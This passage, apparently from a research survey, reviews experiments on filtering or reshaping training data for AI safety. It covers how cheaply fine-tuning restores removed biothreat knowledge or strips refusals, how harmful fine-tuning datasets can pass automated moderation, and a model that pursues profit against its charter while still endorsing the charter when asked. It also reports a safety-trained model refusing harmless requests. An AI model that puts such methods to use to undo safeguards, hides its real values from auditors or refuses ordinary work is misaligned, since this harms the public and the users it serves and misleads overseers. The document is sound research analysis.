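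In one of their tests, a model ranks mutations by their effect and is scored on how well its ranking correlates with laboratory results, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Between the smallest and largest model sizes, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196, while a filtered model's rose by only 0.071, about a third as much. On other proteins, the unfiltered model gained 0.232 and the filtered model 0.231.

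The filter's effect was uneven across virus families, which the average does not show. Among the families with enough examples to measure, one accounted for more than three quarters of the filtered model's loss in predicting viral sequences. For many other families, the researchers could not be confident that the filter had made the model any worse at judging mutations.

In all three studies, "more effective" means that the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models widens. The filtered model can still improve as it grows, as the filtered protein model did by 0.071. A developer who had promised to keep a model below a fixed level of ability could therefore eventually break that promise, even as the filter became "more effective."

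The trend might also reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents the filter misses, or from a few examples in its prompt. The largest model in any of these comparisons had 5 billion parameters, and at the larger sizes the researchers could usually afford only one training run. Roland and colleagues note that nobody has verified whether their trend continues in the largest commercial models.

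### The cost of putting the knowledge back

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, including on the subject the developer removed. Tamper resistance is how hard it is to restore a removed capability this way. It matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The developer of a closed model can control who trains it, unless someone steals the weights.

O'Brien and colleagues report that earlier safeguards typically failed within a few hundred steps of further training. They trained their own filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject. The models improved on that subject but remained noticeably worse than the unfiltered model.

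For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method trains a finished model so that its internal processing breaks down on a dangerous topic. Before any tampering, it worked about as well as filtering. It failed after a little further training, even on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology, while the filtered models learned nothing dangerous from the same articles.

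This is an advantage over methods that hide knowledge a model already has. But O'Brien and colleagues claim only resistance, not robustness. They don't expect filtering to hold up against someone with unlimited good training data, but they hope it will be enough against people who have little.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the 10,000-step runs would cost about $50 in rented chips, and conclude that someone with suitable data could undo the safeguard for less than $100. That limit may be somewhat too low, since the models in *Deep Ignorance* had not fully caught up by the end of those runs, but even a few hundred dollars would be cheap.

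Their own protein models recovered almost completely. The most expensive recovery, for a model with 3 billion parameters, cost between $47 and $79 in computing. Training a model of that size from scratch on the same amount of data would cost around $19,000 at the same prices, using the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter per token. The estimates leave out the cost of finding suitable data, which for proteins is mostly public. The recovered models became slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but by far less than they improved on viral ones.

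*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) raises a further doubt about filtering, based on tests of Evo 2, a genome model trained on filtered data. More training could restore withheld abilities in this model too. Even without more training, some predictions about viruses based on the model's internal activity were comparable to those from a model trained without filtering. The filter may therefore have hidden part of the knowledge instead of preventing the model from acquiring it.

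### Adding suppression to filtering

A filter only withholds text, and leaves open what the model will make of the subject from everything else. Glarou and Jaggi therefore used the removed text as well. Their method, DETER, alternates ordinary training with steps in the opposite direction. Leaving aside the details of the optimiser, the two kinds of step are

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\text{kept text}),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\text{removed text}).$$

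Here $\theta$ is the weights, $\ell$ is the loss, $\eta$ is the step size and $c$ is the suppression strength. The first step makes the words in the kept text more probable, and the second makes the words in the removed text less probable. The researchers took one suppression step after every 50 ordinary steps, with medicine as the forget domain.

They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model:

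| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million tokens | 0.47 million tokens | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million tokens | 1.58 million tokens | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million tokens | 2.09 million tokens | 20 |

Suppression made restoring the removed knowledge to the largest model take 20 times as much training. It barely changed the model's performance on general text and made it a little worse at biology. The advantage of suppression also grew with model size. With filtering alone, the number of tokens needed to restore the knowledge did not grow with model size, even though larger models are supposed to benefit more from filtering. The two findings are compatible because a larger filtered model starts further behind but also learns faster once it gets the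 missing text.

All of these numbers are very small in absolute terms. Training a model with a billion parameters on 2.09 million tokens costs about four cents at the prices in the protein study. Glarou and Jaggi say that every method they tried failed within the budget of their attack.

Their measure may overstate recovery. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, without learning much medicine. On medical questions, the suppressed models still did worse than those with filtering alone, even after much longer retraining.

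A bad classifier also does more harm with suppression than with filtering. If it wrongly flags a harmless document, filtering only removes that document from the training data, but suppression may train the model against it.

One way to compare the studies is to express the cost of recovery as a share of the compute that went into pretraining:

| Removed subject | Parameters | Share of pretraining compute |
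|---|---|---|
| Medicine, filtering alone | 1.03 billion | 0.0005% |
| Medicine, filtering and suppression | 1.03 billion | 0.01% |
| Biothreat-related biology | 6.9 billion | more than 0.055% |
| Viral proteins | 3 billion | 0.25 to 0.42% |

For a model that cost $100 million to pretrain, the same shares would come to about $500, $10,000, more than $55,000, and $250,000 to $420,000. A cost of $500 would stop nobody, and $250,000 to $420,000 might stop most individuals but not a government. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody knows how the share changes with model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to recover, whereas Maiwald and colleagues found that the share of tokens needed grew with model size. Different set-ups may explain part of the disagreement, since Maiwald and colleagues trained all their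 protein models on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more.

Rathi and Radford compared filtering with unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, and found that the kind of filter mattered a lot. For their largest models, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing a leading unlearning method, while undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many.

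### Information supplied in the prompt

A user doesn't need to retrain a filtered model if they can give it the missing information. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant abstract.

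Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupts the model's handling of the topic wherever the information comes from. The researchers got their best overall results by combining it with filtering. But no combination of defenses withstood further training together with an abstract in the prompt.

How serious this is depends on what the attacker lacks. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone whose search tool can find the right paper could also read it without a model. That is true for a single fact in an abstract, but it is less reassuring for a task that requires combining many papers, where a capable assistant would help most. Their test didn't cover such tasks, since one abstract contained the answer to each question.

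The same weakness can be useful to the developer of a closed model, who could withhold dual-use knowledge from the weights and give vetted scientists access to a database that supplies it.

A filtered model can still use information it is given, so the developer may also want to train it to refuse certain requests, which could be harder if the model knows little about the subject. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with token removal learned this better than the unfiltered model and refused health questions about twice as often. The model with document filtering learned it badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. The researchers think that a model can easily distinguish words it has learned to predict from words it hasn't, which is all this task requires. The same models had trouble distinguishing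 one area of medicine from another, so a developer could not expect them to refuse questions about infectious disease while answering those about neurology.

### What the tests measure

None of these experiments measured whether a model could help someone build a weapon. WMDP-Bio tests only factual knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues note that real misuse might also require skills such as interpreting images or using software tools. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lower WMDP scores are only a proxy and do not show that a developer has removed a hazardous capability completely or robustly.

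High scores are equally hard to interpret. Reflection AI, which ran its Beam model on the 408 chemistry questions in WMDP, writes that higher accuracy does not by itself demonstrate that a model could help with chemical weapons. The company had an interest in saying so, since it was releasing the model's weights. But the point is sound, and it also applies to developers who would like to treat a low score as proof of safety. Either conclusion needs evidence connecting test scores to what a person could do with the model, which these experiments don't provide.

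A model can score well above chance (25%) on a multiple-choice test while knowing nothing about the subject. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, which would have beaten both of Chen and colleagues' models on that part of the test if the models' scores there were close to their averages. Their unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance, and some of that margin may have come from such shortcuts.

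An experiment in *Deep Ignorance* gives more direct evidence. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on documents with deliberately false biology, hoping to make them even more ignorant, but the models' scores often went up. False statements shouldn't teach a model the right answers, so the researchers suspect that the training made the models more sensitive to biological terms and better at exploiting patterns in the questions. If scores can rise without any gain in knowledge, a fall in scores may not be entirely due to lost knowledge. Such patterns are harder to exploit when each answer is scored separately, so those results are more convincing than the multiple-choice ones.

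Measuring a model's loss on a body of text avoids the problem of guessing, and it can detect differences between models that are too small to pass any exam. But loss is an even less direct measure of harm than exam scores. Maiwald and colleagues write that no benchmark yet links their measures, such as loss on viral proteins, to biological risk.

The choice of subject is also a compromise. Rathi and Radford used medicine because they could not afford models large enough to show dangerous abilities, even without filtering. Medicine is a broad subject that many web pages discuss, while detailed weapons knowledge is narrow and rare. A filter for weapons knowledge would have fewer documents to find and could remove them with little effect on everything else. But each document it missed would make up a larger share of what the model could learn about the subject. The experiments on medicine don't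 show which of these effects matters more.

Because the proxy knowledge they tested isn't dangerous in itself, O'Brien and colleagues could be relatively open about their data and results, which lets other researchers try to break their models. A study of real weapons knowledge would have to keep much of its data and results secret.

### Whether a filter can be precise enough

Even with perfect tests, dangerous and useful knowledge might be too closely connected to separate. A narrow filter would remove texts about weapons but leave the general chemistry and biology from which a capable model could work out much of what was removed. A filter broad enough to prevent that could make the model useless to chemists and biologists. The problem gets worse as models become better at searching and reasoning, because they depend less on what they have memorised. Roland and colleagues accept part of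 this objection, and write that a clean separation may be impossible with any method when the subjects overlap substantially.

Chen and colleagues found a small drop, as we would expect from a narrow filter if this objection is correct. But the drop would also be small if the classifier were mediocre or the model had little weapons knowledge to begin with, so the result isn't strong evidence for the objection.

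O'Brien agrees that simple filters will struggle to be precise, but thinks it is too early to say how precise a good one could be. His main evidence is that a fairly crude two-stage filter brought WMDP scores close to chance without notably lowering scores on school and college biology. He says much of the damage to ordinary biology disappeared when his team replaced the removed documents with harmless ones from the same field.

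He also questions whether one model has to serve everyone. Few users need advanced virology, so a developer could offer the public a filtered model and give registered scientists a copy trained further on the removed text. Rathi and Radford make a similar proposal. With the modules that Roland and colleagues designed, a developer would need only one training run. In their experiment with five combinations of subjects, that run used a fifth of the compute needed to train five filtered models.

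O'Brien's reply is convincing for small open-weight models, where refusals and monitoring are easy to remove and filtering is one of the few safeguards that last. But "close to chance" describes the results of only one of his two tests. On the harder multiple-choice questions, the filtered models still scored about 34 to 35%. His unfiltered model also scored only 45% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, and it is easier to keep dangerous biology out of a model that has learned little biology of any kind. The objection is about models that can do research, and nobody has published a matched experiment on one.

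## Experiments that clean pretraining data to change behaviour

A model with no knowledge of viruses can still insult its users or help a stalker. To test whether cleaner pretraining data improves a model's behaviour, researchers either have it continue a passage and score the result for toxicity, or send it harmful requests and record the attack success rate, which is the share of requests it complies with. The results depend heavily on whether they test the base model, which has only been pretrained, or the chatbot that later training turns it into, because the two behave quite differently.

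### Toxicity filters

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of C4 and the Pile. In one set of experiments, they tried five toxicity thresholds, removing every document that Perspective API scored above the threshold.

Removing more toxic text from C4 made the models produce less toxic text. But it also made them worse at recognising toxic text, even after fine-tuning for that task, and at answering questions on most subjects. Removing 24% of C4 lowered the average question-answering score by 2.0%, and removing 39% lowered it by 2.7%. Removing only the most toxic 2% made almost no difference.

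Longpre and colleagues point out that the models may have done worse simply because they had less text to learn from. That can't be the whole explanation, because a quality filter that removed 27% of the same corpus raised the average score by 1.2%. Discarding the least toxic 8% of documents raised it by 1.7% and also gave the best scores for recognising toxicity.

Filtering pretraining data for quality made the models' output more toxic. Well-written text is not necessarily clean, and books in the Pile stood out as both high in quality and unusually profane. A developer who filters only for quality may therefore get a model that is more capable but also more toxic.

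### The argument for some exposure

If a filtered model is worse at recognising toxicity, it might also be harder to train out of being toxic. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, propose a mechanism. Networks seem to represent many concepts as directions in their internal activations, and they have more concepts than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. The entanglement of a concept $i$ is its largest overlap with any other:

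$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|,$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length one. Overlap causes trouble for steering, a technique that shifts a model's activations away from an unwanted direction while the model is writing. If toxicity overlaps with some innocent concept by 0.8, subtracting one unit of toxicity also subtracts 0.8 units of the innocent concept. With an overlap of 0.3, the side effect is much smaller.

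Li and colleagues expected rare concepts to be the most entangled. They tested this on a tiny network that had to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions. Rare patterns overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap dropped as the researchers made the rare patterns more common.

They then trained models with a billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of C4, and added different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for racist and obscene posts. The amount of C4 text stayed the same. They measured toxicity with Perspective API on a scale from 0 to 100, using prompts from a test called Toxigen:

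| Measure taken after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Preference training here means direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. The base model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the one trained without it, but after each later intervention it was less toxic. Steering worked best with about 10% 4chan text, and toxicity after steering rose again above that share.

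The most dramatic figure, 2.6, is misleading by itself because strong steering also raised the 4chan model's loss on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23. At that loss, the model gave the average token little more than half its earlier probability. Strong steering raised the other model's loss only to 2.88. Medium steering raised the 4chan model's loss to a similar level, 2.85, so it is easier to compare the 4chan model under medium steering with the other model under strong steering. The 4chan model was still far less toxic on Toxigen, at 8.2 against 19.8, but slightly more toxic on a second set of prompts, at 14.3 against 13.3.

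Preference training provides better evidence. It lowered toxicity on the second set to 13.0 for the 4chan model but only to 29.7 for the other, at almost the same loss. Li and colleagues also attacked the steered models with automatically generated prompts, which succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the other. With 200 prompts, that difference could easily be chance.

The evidence for the mechanism is less direct in these larger models. Simple classifiers could detect toxicity in the internal activity of a model trained with 4chan text about one percentage point more accurately, on average, than in the "clean" model. The "clean" model was probably also trained on some toxic text, since Mendu and colleagues estimated that 2.1% of C4's pages are toxic. The experiment therefore compares a little exposure with a lot, and can't show the effect of no exposure.

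Rathi and Radford found the opposite for medicine, where a model trained with medical tokens removed learned to refuse health questions better than an unfiltered model did. But medicine has its own vocabulary, while an insult can use only common words.

### Rewriting, refusing and tagging

A developer who wants a model to know about cruelty without learning to be cruel can rewrite the harmful text instead of deleting it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined rewriting with several other measures. They scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5, using two classifiers and keeping the higher score, and then treated the text according to its score:

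- For text scored 1 to 3, a small language model wrote new versions that keep the information and explain the risks. It used 12 formats, including podcasts and classroom lectures.
- Text scored 4 or 5 became conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant politely refuses and explains why.
- The researchers then had the model turn these conversations into articles with a moral lesson, which they call moral education.

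One published example of rewriting turned a web page with a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were. The published excerpt no longer mentions Duluth or the date, so rewriting can lose facts too. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) applied a similar idea to 4chan, using a Google model to rewrite 100,000 pairs of posts. The model was told to remove the toxicity, and the aim was to keep any useful knowledge about the world.

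Maini and colleagues also tagged harmful text by inserting a special marker at random points in each unsafe passage, amounting to 5% of its length, so that the model learned to predict the marker near harmful content. When the finished model writes an answer, a search procedure called SafeBeam keeps several candidate continuations. At each step it discards the half most likely to be followed by the marker, then picks the most probable of the rest. SafeBeam thus uses what the model learned about harmful text to filter its output, which would not be possible if the model had never been trained on such text.

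The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of these data, and then gave all of them the same instruction tuning, including examples of refusals. At that point almost none of the attacks worked on any of the models. The differences appeared after a further round of fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, which contain nothing harmful:

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
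|---|---|
| Unmodified text | 38.8% |
| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus tags and SafeBeam | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues think a model can't learn how to respond to unsafe patterns if its training data contains none. But their filter was very broad, removing everything with a score of 1 or more, so the result may not apply to a filter that removes only the worst pages.

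Moral education produced the smallest gain in this sequence, 5.1 percentage points, although they describe it as the largest. Rewriting lowered the attack success rate by 10.2 points, and adding refusals lowered it by 8.5. These figures don't isolate each part's contribution, because a measure added later has fewer successful attacks left to prevent. The last row also changes both the training data and how the model chooses its words. Introducing the tags only during fine-tuning left the attack success rate at about 30%, so the model seems to benefit from seeing them in pretraining.

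Almost all of the improvement came from text that the researchers added. The refusals they added are much like ordinary safety fine-tuning data, but they were used earlier in training and in far larger amounts. Removing harmful text was the one step that didn't help, so a certificate that covered only the removal would leave out the steps that produced the improvement.

A model can also get a low attack success rate by refusing harmless requests. Maini and colleagues tested their model on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful and found no increase in refusals, although their introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that their model refused to describe a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style, calling the style inappropriate, and refused to write an advertisement for nappies because it involved children's products.

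*Beyond Safe Data* proposes adding regular reflections on safety to the pretraining text. Two versions lowered a base model's attack success rate from 9.9% to 2.9% and 1.0%. On what appears to be the same set of prompts, Maini and colleagues measured 44% for their standard base model and 11% for their safety-trained one. Because the baselines are so far apart, readers can't tell from the final rates which method works better.

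### When to begin

Maini and colleagues applied their measures from the start of pretraining. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested whether that was the best time. They trained three models on 600 billion tokens, introducing the rewritten text, refusals and tags from the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. The two models with later introductions trained on only safe text until then, and a fourth model trained on only safe text throughout.

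The best starting point depended on the method used to choose the model's words. With ordinary sampling, the base models that started at 20% or 60% complied with the fewest harmful requests, and the model trained only on safe text complied with the most. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at around 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, starting immediately was usually better, presumably because the model had longer to learn what the tag meant, but the models that started at 20% or 60% still resisted automatically generated attacks better.

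Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a model may need to learn how language and the world work before it can learn much from safety text, and that safety text introduced too early might teach it only shallow rules. The models that started on the safety text earlier also trained on more of it, so the effect of timing is hard to separate from the effect of quantity. The researchers reply that more safety text did not consistently produce safer models.

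The comparison does not include a model trained on unmodified text, so it can't confirm that filtering alone is worse than leaving the data unfiltered. All five researchers had also worked on *Safety Pretraining*, and they reused its data. An independent team would have to repeat the experiment with other data before a developer could rely on a figure such as 20%.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* introduces a description of the desired character from the first token of pretraining and connects it to the assistant in later training. The reasoning is that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can wear away whatever a developer adds at the end.

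### Stories about AI

Tice and colleagues tested whether a model behaves like the AI systems described in its training data. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and changed only the text about AI. For one model, they replaced the roughly 9% of documents that a blocklist flagged as discussing AI or sinister non-human minds. For two others, they left the corpus unfiltered and added stories, articles and lectures written by language models, which made up about 1% of the text. The added text showed AI systems behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

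The new documents described situations like those in the 2,671 test questions drawn from articles, with more than 2,000 documents for the average question. To check that the models had learned more than the answers to these questions, the researchers held back another 1,503, drawn from textbooks, and wrote no documents for them. The table gives the share of misaligned choices by the base models:

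| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and doing both worked no better than only adding good ones. In many of the added stories, an AI considers a harmful action and decides against it. The filtered model's training data contained almost nothing about AI systems in such situations, so training did little to make the model either choose or avoid the harmful action.

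The researchers asked each question with its two options in both orders, so a model that chose at random would score 50%. The 45% and 51% in the first column are both close to that, so the added stories of misaligned AI may have done little more than make the model indifferent between the options. They had no effect on the textbook questions. The drop to 6% on questions without matching documents is much stronger evidence that training data can influence these choices.

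All four models then went through the same later training, which used 2.15 million example conversations followed by preference training. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about aligned AI. Surprisingly, the model trained on the stories of misaligned AI also did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training can correct a behaviour more easily when the model has already learned to represent it. Li and colleagues make the same argument about toxicity.

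Most of the benefit didn't require pretraining from scratch. The researchers took a finished base model and trained it on another billion tokens, half of them from stories of aligned AI. After the later training, it made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such stories throughout. Adding the stories did not protect models against narrow fine-tuning that makes their behaviour worse in general.

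The later training did not directly oppose what the stories had taught, since its safety examples were mostly about users with bad intentions. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when later training does oppose earlier training. The researchers invented a world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. Before fine-tuning, they trained some models on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on text about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned both groups on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice, so that the examples didn't indicate which one mattered.

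When profit and the charter later conflicted, the model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time. In a repeat of the experiment with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour profit, that figure fell to 13%. The model trained to value profit chose profit 92% of the time, but only 46% when 2% of its examples favoured the charter.

In conversation, the model that now pursued profit still endorsed the charter about as often as the model that obeyed it, so an auditor who only asked the models about their values could not have told them apart.

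Baines and colleagues also tested whether reading about a rule is enough to make a model follow it. The fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. Reading about the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model (over 100 billion parameters) and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gain shrank when the documents described those two rules instead of demonstrating them. When the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning on examples, the documents had almost no effect on models that answered without reasoning first.

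A preference for an invented charter may be easier to overturn than habits a model has learned from trillions of tokens. Still, a developer who pretrains a model on good examples would need to know what the later training data contains before promising that the examples' effect will last.

### Clean images and unsafe pictures

*No Safe Dose*, the most thorough test of how much a filter can achieve, trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter image generator on datasets that differed in size and in how many images a safety classifier had labelled unsafe. It then gave each model 10,000 prompts, including 9,000 designed to elicit unsafe images, and used the classifier to judge the results.

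| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of generated pictures |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

As the share of unsafe pictures in their training data rose, the models produced more of them, but the "0%" model still produced many. On the 1,000 harmless prompts, only about 1% of each model's pictures were unsafe, so ordinary users wouldn't notice whether a developer had filtered the data.

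The proportion of unsafe images mattered more than the number. A collection of nearly eight million images with 96,000 unsafe ones led to a rate of 20.6%, while a collection of one million with the same 96,000 led to 26.2%. An audit that reported only the number of unsafe images would omit their proportion, which is more informative.

The researchers argue that the unsafe pictures from the "0%" model come from recombining safe material. A model that has learned to draw houses and fire can draw a burning house, for example, and one of the study's nine unsafe categories is disasters and emergencies. They reach this conclusion by ruling out other explanations:

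- The classifier might have missed unsafe training images. The researchers therefore removed every image that any of four classifiers flagged, but the new model's rate was still 13.6%.
- The training images came from other AI models, which might have caused the problem. Training on 1.5 million real photographs and other web images instead raised the rate to 23.1%.
- Unsafe concepts might come from the text encoder, the component that turns the prompt into numbers for the generator. Removing the direction that represented unsafe content from these numbers made no real difference.

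This argument is plausible but incomplete. The researchers filtered only the images and used an existing text encoder. Using an encoder designed to be safer lowered the rate to 9.6%, so the encoder accounts for part of the problem even if no single direction in it does. Nobody has traced a particular unsafe picture to the safe images it supposedly combines. Classifier errors could also inflate the rate. The four classifiers' estimates for the "0%" model ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%, though even the lowest is far from zero.

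Recombination would also explain why filtering works better for some harms than for others. Nudity and sexual content depended most on the training images, perhaps because a model needs bodies in its training images to draw them accurately. Hateful and self-harm images showed no clear relationship to the share of unsafe training images. Whether a picture is humiliating depends on how its parts are combined, and each part may be harmless. The study did not include illegal images, so it did not measure this relationship for CSAM.

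The researchers then fine-tuned each model on a small collection of attractive pictures that all four classifiers had labelled safe. This raised the "0%" model's unsafe rate from 16.6% to 25.3%, a larger increase than for any other model trained on about eight million images. It remained safer than the model trained with 9.6% unsafe images, but the gap narrowed from 9.8 percentage points to 6.9. A likely reason is that fine-tuning made the model better at drawing realistic pictures of whatever the prompt requested. If so, some of the apparent benefit of filtering came from the model's poor drawing ability.

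### What cleaning costs in general ability

Filtering the images had no measurable effect on picture quality. Filtering text lowered performance only modestly in most of these experiments. The model that Tice and colleagues trained without discussion of AI averaged 48% on seven general tests, compared with 49% for the model trained on unfiltered data. Adding the stories of aligned AI lowered scores by two to four points.

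Factual knowledge can decline more. In the timing study, the model trained only on safe text answered 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, while the one trained with the rewritten text from the start answered 12.7%. Sam and colleagues credit the quality of the rewritten text, which would mean that filtering alone doesn't explain the difference. A developer who deletes sensitive pages without replacing them still loses whatever facts they contained.

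In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) make a more radical case against removing data. They trained models repeatedly on a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, with and without standard quality filters. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample, given enough training. Large enough models even benefited from extra documents with randomly shuffled words.

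They offer a simple model of why size helps. Suppose that the data contains several independent patterns, some useful and some not, and that a simple linear network has room for $r$ of them. Its lowest possible error is

$$\text{error}(r)=\text{noise}+\sum_{j>r}\sigma_j^2,$$

where $\sigma_j$ measures the strength of the $j$-th strongest pattern. A network with little room has to leave out some useful patterns to make space for the junk. Once there is room for everything, the sum is zero and the junk does no damage. This is good news for general ability but not for safety, because a network that has room for the bad patterns has learned them as well.

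The paper extrapolates that, for the whole of Common Crawl, training on raw text would overtake training on text cleaned by one of the standard filters at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times the paper's figure for the largest current training runs, so filtering for quality will still make sense for some time.

We can infer little from this finding about how much a harm filter would reduce a model's performance. The quality filters that Mohri and colleagues tested kept between 2% and 50% of the text, whereas a harm filter usually removes a few per cent. Losing 5% of a corpus matters much less than losing half of it, unless the lost text is unusually valuable. They also judged their models mainly by how well the models predicted three collections of ordinary text, along with some common tests of general ability, and not by whether training on raw data made the models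 behave worse.

They do expect some text to cause lasting damage, such as repeated statements that the capital of France is Copenhagen. A model can ignore random noise, but not a wrong answer that looks exactly like a right one. A page on which someone asks for help and gets abuse may be more like that wrong answer than like noise.

### Why the results conflict

Removing harmful data made behaviour better in some of these experiments and worse in others, but the researchers removed different things and tested at different stages:

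| Study | What the filtered model lacked | Stage of the test | Effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Text with high toxicity scores | After pretraining | Less toxic output |
| Li and colleagues | Added 4chan posts | After pretraining | Less toxic output |
| Li and colleagues | Added 4chan posts | After steering or preference training | More toxic output |
| Maini and colleagues | All text scored 1 or more for harm | After two rounds of fine-tuning | More compliance with harmful requests |
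| Tice and colleagues | Discussion of AI | After pretraining | Fewer misaligned choices |
| *No Safe Dose* | Images labelled unsafe | After pretraining and after fine-tuning | Fewer unsafe pictures |

In these comparisons, filtering always improved the behaviour of models that had only been pretrained. The unfavourable results come from language models after further training or steering, when good behaviour depends partly on recognising what to avoid. The image generators had not been trained to refuse requests and could only succeed or fail at drawing what the prompt described, so knowing less about harmful content improved their behaviour even after fine-tuning.

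This explanation fits the table, but the evidence that filtering backfires is still weak. For toxicity, it comes from models with a billion parameters and text from an unusually vile forum. For harmful requests, it is a difference of five percentage points between two models, one of which was trained on data with everything even mildly sensitive removed. Nobody has shown that a narrow filter, such as one for instructions on making weapons, makes a model more willing to help with other crimes.

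Developers of released models rarely rely on filtering alone. Reflection AI filtered the pretraining data for its Beam model, then trained one copy of the pretrained model on safety and combined what that copy had learned with the skills of another. So if Beam refuses a harmful request, an outsider can't tell whether the filter made any difference. To find out, the company would have to pretrain Beam again without the filter and repeat all the later training.

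## Fine-tuning experiments on harm that content labels miss

Researchers have fine-tuned models on examples that each looked acceptable, and the models behaved worse afterward, sometimes on subjects the examples didn't cover. This happened even though fine-tuning datasets are small enough to read in full, which should make content labels work much better on them than on a web crawl.

### How fine-tuning services screen data

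Some AI companies sell fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads example conversations, the company trains a version of its model on them, and the customer uses that version through the company's servers. The company can therefore check both the data and the trained model before anyone uses the model.

Microsoft checks both the training data and the fine-tuned model, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4o and GPT-4. Before training, it scans the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds anything above a set severity. After training, it simulates conversations with the new model and looks for the same four harms in the answers. Customers can't deploy a model whose rate of harmful answers exceeds the permitted limit, or change the thresholds.

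OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a test of the finished model in 13 categories, including threats, propaganda, and instructions for illegal acts. If too many answers fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category. OpenAI is phasing out its fine-tuning service and has closed it to new customers, though existing customers can keep training models for some months.

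Neither document gives the thresholds or the error rates. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer complains that the company rejected clean data as an "unsafe training file". In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer reports that a dataset that had once produced an approved model later failed with the same settings. A reply said that OpenAI had since rolled out an update. These are anecdotes, but the second suggests that passing depends partly on which version of the test is running.

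Content labels can also miss harm because no category covers it. A security flaw in a program and a wrong answer about brakes fit none of Microsoft's four categories. OpenAI's list includes advice that violates its policies, which may or may not cover the answer about brakes. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) also confirmed in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* that datasets designed to make a model harmful can pass automated moderation.

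### Ordinary data and weaker refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that a little fine-tuning could undo a chatbot's training to refuse harmful requests. One such run cost 20 cents, according to a policy brief on the work from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024). The model then helped with many kinds of harmful request that the training examples had not covered. The brief interprets this to mean that fine-tuning removed the guardrails from behaviour the model already had, rather than adding new bad behaviour.

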